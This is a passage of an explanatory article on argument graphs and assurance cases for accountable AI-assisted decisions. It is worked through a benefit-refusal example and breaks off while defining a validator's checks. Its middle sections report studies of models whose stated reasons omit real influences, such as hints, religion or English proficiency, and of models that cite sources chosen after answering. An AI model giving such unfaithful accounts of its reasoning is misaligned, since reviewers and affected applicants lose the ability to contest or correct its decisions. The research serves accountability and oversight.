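# Compliance-by-construction argument graphs: claims, assumptions, warrants and evidence for accountable AI-assisted decisions

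## What are argument graphs and assurance cases?

An argument graph is a network that records what supports a conclusion and what counts against it. Each node has a type, such as claim, evidence or assumption, and each link shows that one node supports or attacks another. Argument graphs draw on the study of everyday and legal argument and on assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case, and they have used safety cases for more than fifty years to persuade regulators that hazardous systems are fit to run.

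A similar need arises when an organisation uses AI to help make a decision. A welfare office may refuse a benefit after an AI system has summarised the applicant's file, or a manufacturer may seek certification for a medical device with documents that an AI system helped to write. An appeal body can reject the office's reasons and overturn the refusal, and the certifying authority can reject the manufacturer's reasons and withhold approval. Whoever reviews the reasons has to be able to find each statement, see what it is based on and dispute the reasoning that connects the two.

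The AI system in such work is often a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent text in answer to a prompt. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a document collection, and the model then writes from them. Moghaddam (2026) points out in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* that fetching the right passages does not guarantee that the text meets every legal and procedural obligation. A model may be given the correct rule and still leave out an identity check that the procedure demands. Moghaddam proposes that the model draft an argument graph instead of free text, and that the draft enter the official record only if it passes fixed checks.

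### The parts of an assurance case

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and convincing argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a machine, service or organisation will do what it is meant to do for a stated use and in stated surroundings. The case starts with one top-level claim, which its author divides into smaller and smaller subclaims until each of the lowest can rest directly on evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record.

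Two kinds of step hold the structure together, and Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, assesses them differently. A reasoning step leads from subclaims to the claim above them and has the logical form

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c.

The subclaims are joined by "and", so if any one of them fails, that step no longer supports c. An evidential step leads from a test or a record to one of the lowest claims. Several items may each partly support the same claim, and a reviewer has to weigh them together.

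Older methods of assurance often provided evidence without stating the argument. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but doesn't state why meeting them makes the software good enough. The committee that wrote the guidelines presumably had reasons. An assurance case writes such reasons down so that reviewers can challenge them.

### From accident inquiries to a standard notation

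The British nuclear industry began to use safety cases for reactor design in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a wider basis, arguing that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Accidents at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, where 28 people died in 1974, and in Seveso, Italy, led to European rules that required hazardous sites to produce a safety report. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75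 percent within a decade of the adoption of safety cases, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other changes after the disaster.

Explicit arguments in safety cases came from the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more of its functions, including the emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the existing kind of safety case, so they required an argument to explain how the evidence met the safety goals. For years afterwards, authors wrote that argument as continuous prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, describe cases that were growing in size, complexity and cost. Rushby quotes their 1995 complaint that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the reasoning, so that "the onus on discovering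 the argument was on the reader".

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was one answer to this problem. Researchers at the University of York created it in the early 1990s. A group of industrial and academic users developed a common standard between 2007 and 2011, and the third version followed in 2021. GSN is now the most used graphical notation for assurance cases, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). By the late 1990s, military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and the nuclear industry all required explicit safety cases, according to *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield). Standards for road vehicles and aircraft software have since adopted the idea, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a safety case with certain submissions for infusion pumps. Even with a graphical notation, the cases can still be long. Yu and colleagues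 cite one for an air traffic control system that exceeds 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice.

### Toulmin's six parts of an argument

The York researchers borrowed heavily from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Toulmin objected to the idea that formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, could be a universal science of good reasoning, and took the law court as a better model. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) uses Toulmin's own example to explain the resulting scheme through the questions a challenger might ask.

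Suppose a speaker makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. The grounds, which Toulmin at first called data, are the facts that support the claim, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, here that a person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the speaker should say that Harry is "presumably" British, and that word is the qualifier. The backing is what supports the warrant if a listener doubts it, here the nationality statutes. The rebuttal consists of the exceptions: Harry's parents may have been aliens, or he may have become an American citizen.

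Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, fit the six parts into a single sentence pattern: grounds, so (qualifier) claim, since warrant, on account of backing, except when rebuttal. They also turn it into a formal rule. Slightly simplified, a warrant w with one exception becomes

w: G₁, …, Gₙ, Backed(w), ∼R ⇒ C.

Together, the grounds G₁ to Gₙ, the statement that the warrant has backing, and the assumption that the exception R does not hold create a presumption in favour of the claim C. If someone establishes R, the assumption no longer holds and the argument fails. Toulmin was ambiguous about whether a rebuttal also proves the opposite of the claim. Bex and Prakken decide that it only stops the warrant from applying.

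The warrant is the part people most easily overlook. It is a general rule that permits a certain kind of conclusion, whereas the grounds are facts about the particular case. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *GroundWork*, which describes the argument-editing system they built, that authors often leave the warrant unstated. *Toulmin’s Warrants* (2002) argues that many who adopted the scheme distorted the concept. Yet disputes over official decisions are often about the warrant. For example, a welfare office might refuse a benefit because a bank statement shows savings above the limit. The applicant may accept every figure on the statement but dispute the rule by which the office counted the whole of a joint account as her own.

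Toulmin also distinguished grounds from facts that only rule out an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens rules out one possible rebuttal and so strengthens that presumption. There is no argument without the fact of his birthplace, but leaving out the fact about his parents only leaves an exception unchecked. A file that lists both under "evidence" hides this difference.

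Rushby, a prominent critic of Toulmin's influence on assurance, calls it unfortunate. Toulmin's scheme loses an advantage of deductive logic, which lets a reader check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the subject. Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim. If they only suggest it, a premise is missing, and whoever writes the case should find and add it, because nobody can estimate the size of a gap that nobody can describe. All remaining doubt then lies in the evidential steps. Rushby answers the objection that deductive steps are very hard to write by saying that the difficulty may accurately reflect how hard the task is. The two positions are closer than they look for rules with known exceptions, because Toulmin's rebuttal becomes an explicit premise that the exception does not apply, as the formal rule above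 suggests. They differ on exceptions that nobody has thought of, because only Toulmin's "presumably" allows for them.

### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

GSN has six principal elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states one claim as a full proposition. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim, so its text is a noun phrase such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals below it. The other three elements provide the information needed to interpret these. A context defines terms or limits the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated, and a justification gives the rationale for a goal or strategy.

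Two relations connect the elements. SupportedBy, an arrow with a solid head, runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, an arrow with a hollow head, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. An assumption holds for the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

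An example from the standard, which Rushby reproduces, has the top goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Two goals support it. One states that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, the other that they built the software with a degree of rigour appropriate to those hazards. Under the first, a strategy argues over each hazard in turn and leads to three further goals:

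- hazard H1 has been eliminated;
- hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year;
- hazard H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year.

The solutions are formal verification and a fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could combine into an accident. The diagram also includes the assumption that all hazards have been identified. If that assumption is false, the system can be unsafe even when all three lower goals are true.

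The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that the notation documents an argument but does not prove that the argument is true. An arrow records the author's assertion that the lower elements are enough to support the upper one, and the reader has to judge whether they are.

### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and the place of the warrant

The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed. Its basic elements are a claim about a property of the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra use "evidence" broadly to include facts, assumptions and lower-level subclaims. The argument may be a formal proof, a statistical inference or a qualitative appeal to good practice, and they prefer these in that order, other things being equal. CAE users tend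 to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely more on the layout of the whole diagram.

| Role | Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to justify | Claim | Goal | Claim |
| What it rests on | Grounds | Solution or supporting goal | Evidence or subclaim |
| Why that supports the claim (the warrant) | Warrant | Strategy, between goals only; no element between solution and goal | Argument |
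| Why the warrant holds | Backing | Justification attached to a strategy | Also in the argument |
| Strength of the claim | Qualifier | No separate element | No separate element |
| Exceptions | Rebuttal | Nearest match: an assumption that the exception is absent | Nearest match: an assumption or side claim |
| Scope and definitions | No separate part | Context | No separate basic element |

GSN corresponds only approximately to Toulmin's model. Bishop and colleagues equate the CAE argument with Toulmin's warrant and backing combined, but relate GSN's strategies, subgoals and solutions only loosely to warrants and grounds. People writing GSN arguments may also omit the strategy between a goal and its subgoals when they think the connection is obvious. Rushby objects that readers may then fill in different reasons without noticing.

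The gap is wider at the bottom of the diagram. GSN does not permit a link from a strategy to a solution, so the core notation has no element that explains why a piece of evidence supports the claim directly above it. An extension lets authors mark the link between evidence and claim and attach a separate argument about how much confidence it deserves. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) instead gives each evidential step its own argument node, as CAE does. The choice matters when a language model drafts the text, because the model can attach a genuine passage to an unrelated claim, and in a diagram without warrants that link looks the same as a sound one.

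### Why the structure is a graph

Small assurance cases often look like trees, in which every element has a single parent. But in real arguments, one element can support several others. In the GSN example above, one fault tree analysis supports the goals for both H2 and H3. GSN therefore allows an element to have several parents, but it forbids loops, so no goal can directly or indirectly support itself. This structure is called a directed acyclic graph.

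A graph makes it easier to find every claim affected when a shared piece of evidence fails. In the benefit case, the same bank statement might support the claims that the applicant's savings exceed the limit and that she lives at a certain address. A tree would contain the statement twice, and a clerk who corrected one copy could miss the other. A graph contains it once, with a link to each claim. If the statement turns out to belong to another person of the same name, a reviewer can follow the links to both claims that have lost their support. The links also show that the two claims rest on the same evidence and so should not be treated as independently confirmed.

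Assumptions can also be shared across branches. In a mathematical example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a claim that contains the expression x/y makes sense only if y is not zero. An author may establish that condition in one place and rely on it in many others, and the argument is then no longer a tree. In a welfare decision, every finding about the applicant's income, savings and household may rest on the assumption that the documents on file belong to her.

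Objections add another kind of link. In the graph that Vink and colleagues use, grounds point to a claim and backing points to a warrant. A rebuttal may point to a claim, its grounds or its warrant, so an objector can mark the exact part in dispute. Moghaddam defines the argument graph of the 2026 proposal as a typed directed multigraph, in which two nodes may have more than one link between them. Unlike the GSN rule, that definition alone does not exclude circular support.

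### What accountability requires

Accountability begins with somebody who has to answer for the decision. Certification has well-established roles for this. In the process Yu and colleagues describe, the organisation that develops the system prepares the assurance case and reviews it first, and the certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Toulmin similarly treats a claim as an assertion that its maker is committed to and must justify when challenged. A language model can draft the sentence that a claimant's savings exceed the limit, but the official or agency that adopts the sentence must answer for it, so the record has to name that official or agency.

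Someone who did not write the record must also be able to check it. Reviewers usually know less about a system than its developers, and Yu and colleagues note that when reviewers have to search hundreds of pages for the reasoning, they may comment on the presentation and neglect the argument. A graph can save them some of that searching by linking a claim to the exact passage or test result behind it. It can also list the assumptions that nobody has confirmed. The reviewer must still judge whether the passage or result is good evidence.

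Finally, the person affected needs a way to contest the decision. Moghaddam draws on earlier accountability research to argue that good explanations are not enough, and that systems must support review, audit and contestation throughout the decision process. A certification authority already has this power, because the product cannot go ahead without its approval. A benefit applicant is in a weaker position because she usually learns the reasons after the refusal and has no expert staff to examine them. To challenge how the office treated her joint account, she must be able to see that the office relied on it and under which rule. The office must also be obliged to reply and able to reverse its decision.

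## How does an argument graph differ from an explanation written afterwards?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a person or program writes afterwards. Most refusal letters contain one. An argument graph can hold the same reasons, but under compliance by construction, a fixed program, the validator, checks them before the decision enters the official record.

### One refusal in two forms

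Suppose that a benefit has a savings limit of €6,000 and that an applicant shares a bank account with her sister, which holds €9,200. The office refuses the benefit and asks a language model to write the reasons. The model produces this paragraph:

> We have considered your application carefully. Your bank statement shows savings of €9,200, which is above the limit of €6,000. No exception applies in your case, so we cannot award the benefit.

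The paragraph reads well and its figures are correct. As a graph, here laid out as a table, the same reasons look less finished.

| Statement | Type | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant does not qualify for the benefit | Claim | All the statements below |
| Savings above €6,000 rule out the benefit unless an exception applies | Rule | The paragraph of the regulations that sets the limit |
| Her savings are €9,200 | Claim | The bank statement, together with the assumption about ownership |
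| The whole balance of the joint account is hers | Assumption | None; an official has to approve it |
| No exception applies | Claim | None |

Moghaddam requires every claim to link to at least one piece of evidence, unless the draft labels it as an assumption for a person to approve. This draft fails because nothing supports the claim about exceptions. The labelled assumption also shows an official what the refusal depends on. If half the money belongs to the sister, the applicant has €4,600 and is below the limit.

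The paragraph came too late to prevent the refusal, whereas a failed check on the graph can still change the outcome. The check comes before the entry in the record, but an official could already have made up her mind and then requested a graph to support it. Asking a model for reasons before it answers can also change the answer, though not necessarily for the better. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that doing so changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the models' choices.

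Each statement in the graph also needs its own support. In the paragraph, the correct bank balance makes the sentence about exceptions seem more credible, although the bank statement has no bearing on it. The missing support appears in the graph as an empty place but is easy to miss in the prose. This works only for statements that somebody has included. If the draft had never mentioned exceptions, the table would have no empty cell for them.

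An argument graph and an explanation written afterwards differ in structure and timing, but the two differences don't always occur together. A careful official can write prose with a source for every sentence, and an office facing an appeal can draw up a graph months after the refusal. That late graph would show its gaps, but it could not have stopped the refusal.

### Justifying a decision and explaining an output

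Justifying a decision means giving reasons that support it under the rules that apply, which is different from explaining what caused a model's output. For example, a model might recommend refusal because the application contains clumsy English, but then cite the applicant's savings as the reason. If the savings do exceed the limit, the model's text justifies the refusal but misdescribes why the model recommended it.

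Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction about models that give accounts of human decisions. A model may predict what a person will choose and write a plausible rationale without having identified why the person chose it. People have the same difficulty with their own decisions. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly altered the outcome of a choice and the participants still gave convincing reasons for it. An official's written reasons may therefore not record why the official made the decision either.

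A drafted graph can supply a justification, but no link in it records how the model would have responded to a different file.

For most applicants, the justification is the more useful of the two because it gives them a rule and facts they can dispute. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) doubt that members of the public should have to understand and evaluate the models that affect them, especially when they have little choice about being subject to them. An applicant who suspects discrimination does need evidence about causes, but her own file seldom provides it because it requires a comparison with similar applicants.

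An auditor needs the justification for individual decisions. To check whether the office treats similar cases alike, the auditor also needs records and tests that cover many decisions.

To correct a model's error, an engineer needs to know its cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model would do with an edited input. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This showed that the names had misled the model, which is a cause an engineer can act on. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI system to predict the effect of such edits better than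 it could from the transcript alone. For now, an engineer learns more about causes by changing the input and running the model again.

### Do models' stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions:

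- causal relevance: altering a stated step can alter the conclusion;
- causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated steps and not on an unstated motive;
- completeness: the steps include every critical cause;
- soundness: the steps meet a standard of correct reasoning, such as logic or the law.

They apply soundness less strictly than their other criteria, because a model may reason badly and still describe that reasoning accurately. Of 1,000 sampled papers that used chains of thought, they classified 217 as relying on that text as a true account of the model's reasoning.

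Doubts about that reliance go back to at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers by reordering the options and found that the models' explanations never mentioned the order. More recent studies have tested more models, and one, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), used decisions much like the benefit case. The researchers gave seven models applications for loans, jobs and university places. Another language model edited each application into pairs that differed in one trait, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. A trait counted as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

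In the loan task, with 2,500 synthetic applications, such traits shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Three of the models had approval rates 2.1 to 4.8 points higher when the edit made the applicant seem more proficient in English. The edits may sometimes have changed more than the intended trait, and some unstated factors may be legitimate. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. The shifts are large enough to matter to an office that processes thousands of applications, and nobody could have found them by reading the stated reasons one at a time.

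Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used multiple-choice questions, where the cause of a changed answer is easier to control. Young gave 12 models 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the answer in the hint. A judging model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

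The result depends on how researchers word the hints and judge the replies. A second method of judging the same cases gave 82.6%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. Young attributes part of that difference to more explicit hints.

In Young's comparison, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, and an answer to a multiple-choice question may leave little room for such remarks. The gap is still relevant to argument graphs because a drafted graph is also a final answer, so an auditor who sees only the graph may miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

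Other experiments test when a model settles on its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at least once in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (word fragments) on average. This extra text may be a check on the answer and need not be false. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it reports interventions inside the models. The researchers could predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and they could change the answer by altering that activity. Models steered to a wrong answer sometimes invented premises to fit it, and sometimes gave premises from which it did not follow.

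Researchers disagree about how much the hint experiments prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests may overstate the problem. An account that omits an influence is incomplete, but the steps the model wrote may still have contributed to the answer. The omission can still be serious in a benefit decision if the model doesn't mention that the applicant's religion or command of the language influenced the answer.

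In an argument graph, the drafting model marks its own assumptions, but it may not identify the ones on which the decision depends. In a related test, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions that would decide a recommendation. It then ran the models many times and looked for sub-questions on which the runs disagreed and which might have altered the conclusion. The sub-questions named in advance had little relation to those found in the repeated runs. An official who checks only the assumptions the model has flagged may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

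### Can a graph be a rationalisation too?

Critics can use this evidence against argument graphs. A model that can settle on a refusal and then write a persuasive paragraph to justify it can also fill in claims, warrants and evidence after the decision. The graph would then be a rationalisation too, and it might deceive more readers than the paragraph because it looks like the product of a method.

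The links to evidence answer only part of this objection, even though each one leads to a real document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model with access to a document collection states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so, the citation is correct. But the model may have produced the answer from its training and searched for a matching passage afterwards, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. A reader cannot tell which happened, because the printed answer is the same in both cases.

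To detect citations chosen after an answer was written, researchers planted words from a statement in a model's answer in passages that the model had not cited for it, then ran the model again. The citation moved to the altered passage in up to 57% of cases. That figure came from a single model, and the experiment had no control run without planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with such a control. Their model answered a question from five retrieved passages and ended each sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited, changed nothing else, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, citing an article about Ledger. After they added four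 words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

They measure the effect as

attributable rate = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites the same passage | no words planted).

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Without the planted words, the model receives its original input and, because its settings exclude randomness, repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control made a large difference in another version of the test, which planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The raw rate, which counted any citation of the altered passage, was 79 to 90%, but the rate without planted words was 100%, so the raw rate was high because of how the test selected passages.

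For the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main test gave these rates:

| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that followed the planted words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits the NQ and HAGRID results, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven.

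They also tested three search systems that other researchers had built from the same base model using reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results, in this case mainly correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the base model, and one did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. It also gave all the systems the same five passages, although developers had trained the three to search for themselves.

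The test measures how easily planted words can shift a citation to another passage, which only indirectly indicates what the model relied on. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain the words of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this happened. The test can also miss a model that answers from memory and cites the right passage every time. The rates are best read as evidence that post-rationalisation occurs and that its frequency varies with the material, not as an error rate for benefit files.

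Part of the objection disappears if the decision is calculated from the graph. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built such a system for choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model extracts arguments for and against each treatment from clinical guidelines and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then does the rest. If v is the starting score of a treatment, s the combined strength of the arguments for it and a that of the arguments against it, the final strength is

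v + (1 − v)(s − a) when s is at least as large as a, and
v − v(a − s) when a is larger.

With a starting score of 0.5, one supporting argument of strength 0.6 and one objection of strength 0.8, the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Removing the objection raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so anyone can confirm that the objection caused the lower result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes a program for yes-or-no decisions that revises its assessment when a user edits the graph. These graphs explain how the scores produce the output, but not why the model gave the objection 0.8 rather than 0.3. Moghaddam's validator, by contrast, accepts or rejects a graph and does not calculate the decision from it.

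### When is a sound justification enough?

A defender of drafted graphs can reply that a justification may be sound whatever produced it. Mathematicians accept a proof if its steps are valid, even if its author first guessed the result. Likewise, if the regulations set a limit of €6,000 and the applicant alone owns €9,200, the refusal is justified whether the model reasoned from the bank statement or attached it afterwards. An official can check the rule, the balance and the ownership without knowing anything about the model. The official can also catch many of the faults that the steering experiments produced, by finding that a premise has no genuine source or that a conclusion does not follow.

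The reply works well for rules that leave little room for judgement, but it fails when the same facts can support either outcome. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task, two applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other, with the same debt and income, on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the concern. Over the whole set, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Each decision has a respectable justification on its own, so a graph of either could link every claim to genuine evidence. The unequal treatment would appear only when somebody compared the two.

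It also fails when a decision's lawfulness depends on what influenced it. English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, requires public decision-makers to consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information, and forbids unlawful discrimination. A refusal can therefore be unlawful even when a permissible reason for it has been written down.

A graph can also omit evidence. If refusal has already been decided, the model may retrieve the statement for the joint account and leave out the sister's letter that explains who paid in the money. The remaining links can all be correct, so a reviewer can discover the omission only by knowing what else was in the file, which the graph alone does not show.

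### Reviewing the process instead of the model

Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability as an alternative to focusing on explanations of the model. A decision process is reviewable if the organisations behind it keep the technical and organisational records that others need to assess it. The records cover commissioning the system, building the model, making individual decisions and investigating those decisions later.

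Their model is again English administrative law. Courts there ask whether an official followed a proper process, and do not usually ask whether the outcome was the best one. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although failing to give them can sometimes be unlawful. To apply the rule about relevant information to a system that uses machine learning, a reviewer examines which factors the designers selected, what training data they used, what information went into the particular decision and how staff used the output. The reviewer can do much of this without understanding how the model works internally.

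Cobbe and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the model, which is that many faults start elsewhere, for example in an organisation's purpose for using it or in a mistaken assumption about the task. If the benefit office had configured its search step to fetch bank statements but not letters, every refusal involving a joint account might have the same defect. Even a perfect explanation of the model's reasoning would not mention the letters, because the model never received them. A record of the configuration and the documents fetched could reveal the cause, but only if it also showed what the file contained.

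An argument graph supplies the part of this larger record that gives the reasons for an individual decision. Moghaddam cites Cobbe and colleagues and adds provenance records, which document the sources, programs and people behind each graph. Even complete records of that kind would not show whether clumsy English had influenced the model. An auditor would still have to test for that by running paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

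Reviewability is a framework, not a tested system. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because indiscriminate records can invade privacy and their volume can make important information hard to find. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The applicant might need a single page about the joint account and the rule the office applied to it, while an auditor would need the search settings and the outcomes of similar cases.

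## How does a drafted argument get into the decision record?

In Moghaddam's proposed process, a language model drafts an argument graph for a case, and the validator tests the draft against five conditions. If the draft meets all five, the system stores it in the decision record. Otherwise, the system lists the failures and starts a repair.

### Earlier uses of "by construction"

The phrase "by construction" comes from software engineering. Anthony Hall and colleagues at Praxis Critical Systems developed a method for writing safety-critical programs that combined rigorous requirements work, mathematical specification and automatic analysis of the source code. A summary of the method, *Correctness by Construction*, reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code.

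Schwarzkopf, Kohler and colleagues (2019), in *Position*, called for databases that comply "by construction" with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The law entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, to its erasure. Companies often need hand-written queries to find everything they hold on one person. Schwarzkopf and colleagues proposed storing each user's data in a separate section and deriving all shared tables from those sections. To answer an access request, the company would send the user a copy of her section. To erase her data, it would delete the section, and the system would then remove or adapt any data derived from it. Dak Albab, Sharma and colleagues, including Schwarzkopf, have since built K9db, a database that makes data ownership explicit for the same purpose.

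Moghaddam cites none of this work and uses the phrase differently. In the earlier methods, people build the system in a way that makes faults unlikely or impossible. In Moghaddam's approach, a language model can still draft a faulty graph, and only the check keeps the fault out of the record.

Automated theorem proving is a closer comparison. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model proposing a proof that a separate program, such as Lean, has to accept. Lean's acceptance means that the theorem follows from its premises, whereas acceptance by Moghaddam's validator means only that the graph meets the listed conditions. Bowers and Ludäscher (2026) also separate generation by AI from independent verification of the evidence, using the philosophical terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification".

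### Six types of node, and no warrant

Moghaddam defines six types of node:

- A claim is a proposition that somebody has to justify, such as "Eligibility criterion X is satisfied".
- A rule is a requirement of law, policy or procedure, in formal terms, that constrains claims.
- Evidence is an admissible excerpt from a source, such as a document, an official record, a sensor log or a statute.
- An assumption is a premise that the available evidence does not fully support. The draft must flag it for review.
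- An inference, or strategy, is a pattern of justification that links subclaims to a top-level claim.
- An uncertainty node states a qualifier or a bound, such as a level of confidence or a known gap in the facts.

An uncertainty node is attached to a claim and cannot replace evidence. A drafted claim that an applicant "probably" lives in the town still needs a source for her residence.

The same legal text can appear in a graph twice, because statutes count as evidence and their requirements count as rules. A reader can therefore compare the wording of a regulation with the formal requirement that somebody derived from it.

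None of the six types is called a warrant, although Moghaddam draws on Toulmin and on argument models with explicit warrants. Two types can partly serve as warrants. A rule can state the general principle behind a conclusion, and an inference node can explain how several subclaims together establish the claim above them. But neither is required between a piece of evidence and the claim it supports. A payslip can link directly to a claim about income, with no explanation of why it is good evidence. Core GSN likewise does not require an explanation of why a solution supports its goal.

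Moghaddam gives no matching list of link types. The conditions refer to links to evidence, and to rebuttals and attacks, which have no node type. Whoever builds the system would have to define these links before two offices could exchange graphs.

### The five conditions

The validator computes a predicate, a statement that is either true or false, which Moghaddam writes as Valid(AG, Π). AG is the argument graph. Π is the set of rules, procedures and governance constraints in force. Written out, the definition is

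Valid(AG, Π) = evidence completeness AND evidence admissibility AND rule coverage AND local non-contradiction AND provenance completeness.

The savings refusal failed the evidence completeness condition, which requires every claim to be linked to evidence or labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. Taken literally, this applies to the top-level claim too, although in an assurance case that claim normally rests on subclaims alone. A programmer could require a direct link to evidence for every claim, or could accept a claim whose subclaims have evidence. The worked example below uses the second reading because it fits Moghaddam's description of a top-level claim that divides into supported subclaims.

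Evidence is admissible only if its source belongs to an authorised class, such as an approved collection of statutes or an approved type of record, and the office is allowed to use it for this purpose. A post on a tenants' forum would fail because nobody has authorised forums as a source. An applicant's medical file might be reliable and still fail if data protection rules bar the housing office from using it.

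For rule coverage, Π has to list the subclaims and procedural steps that each class of top-level claim requires. If c is the top-level claim, the condition is

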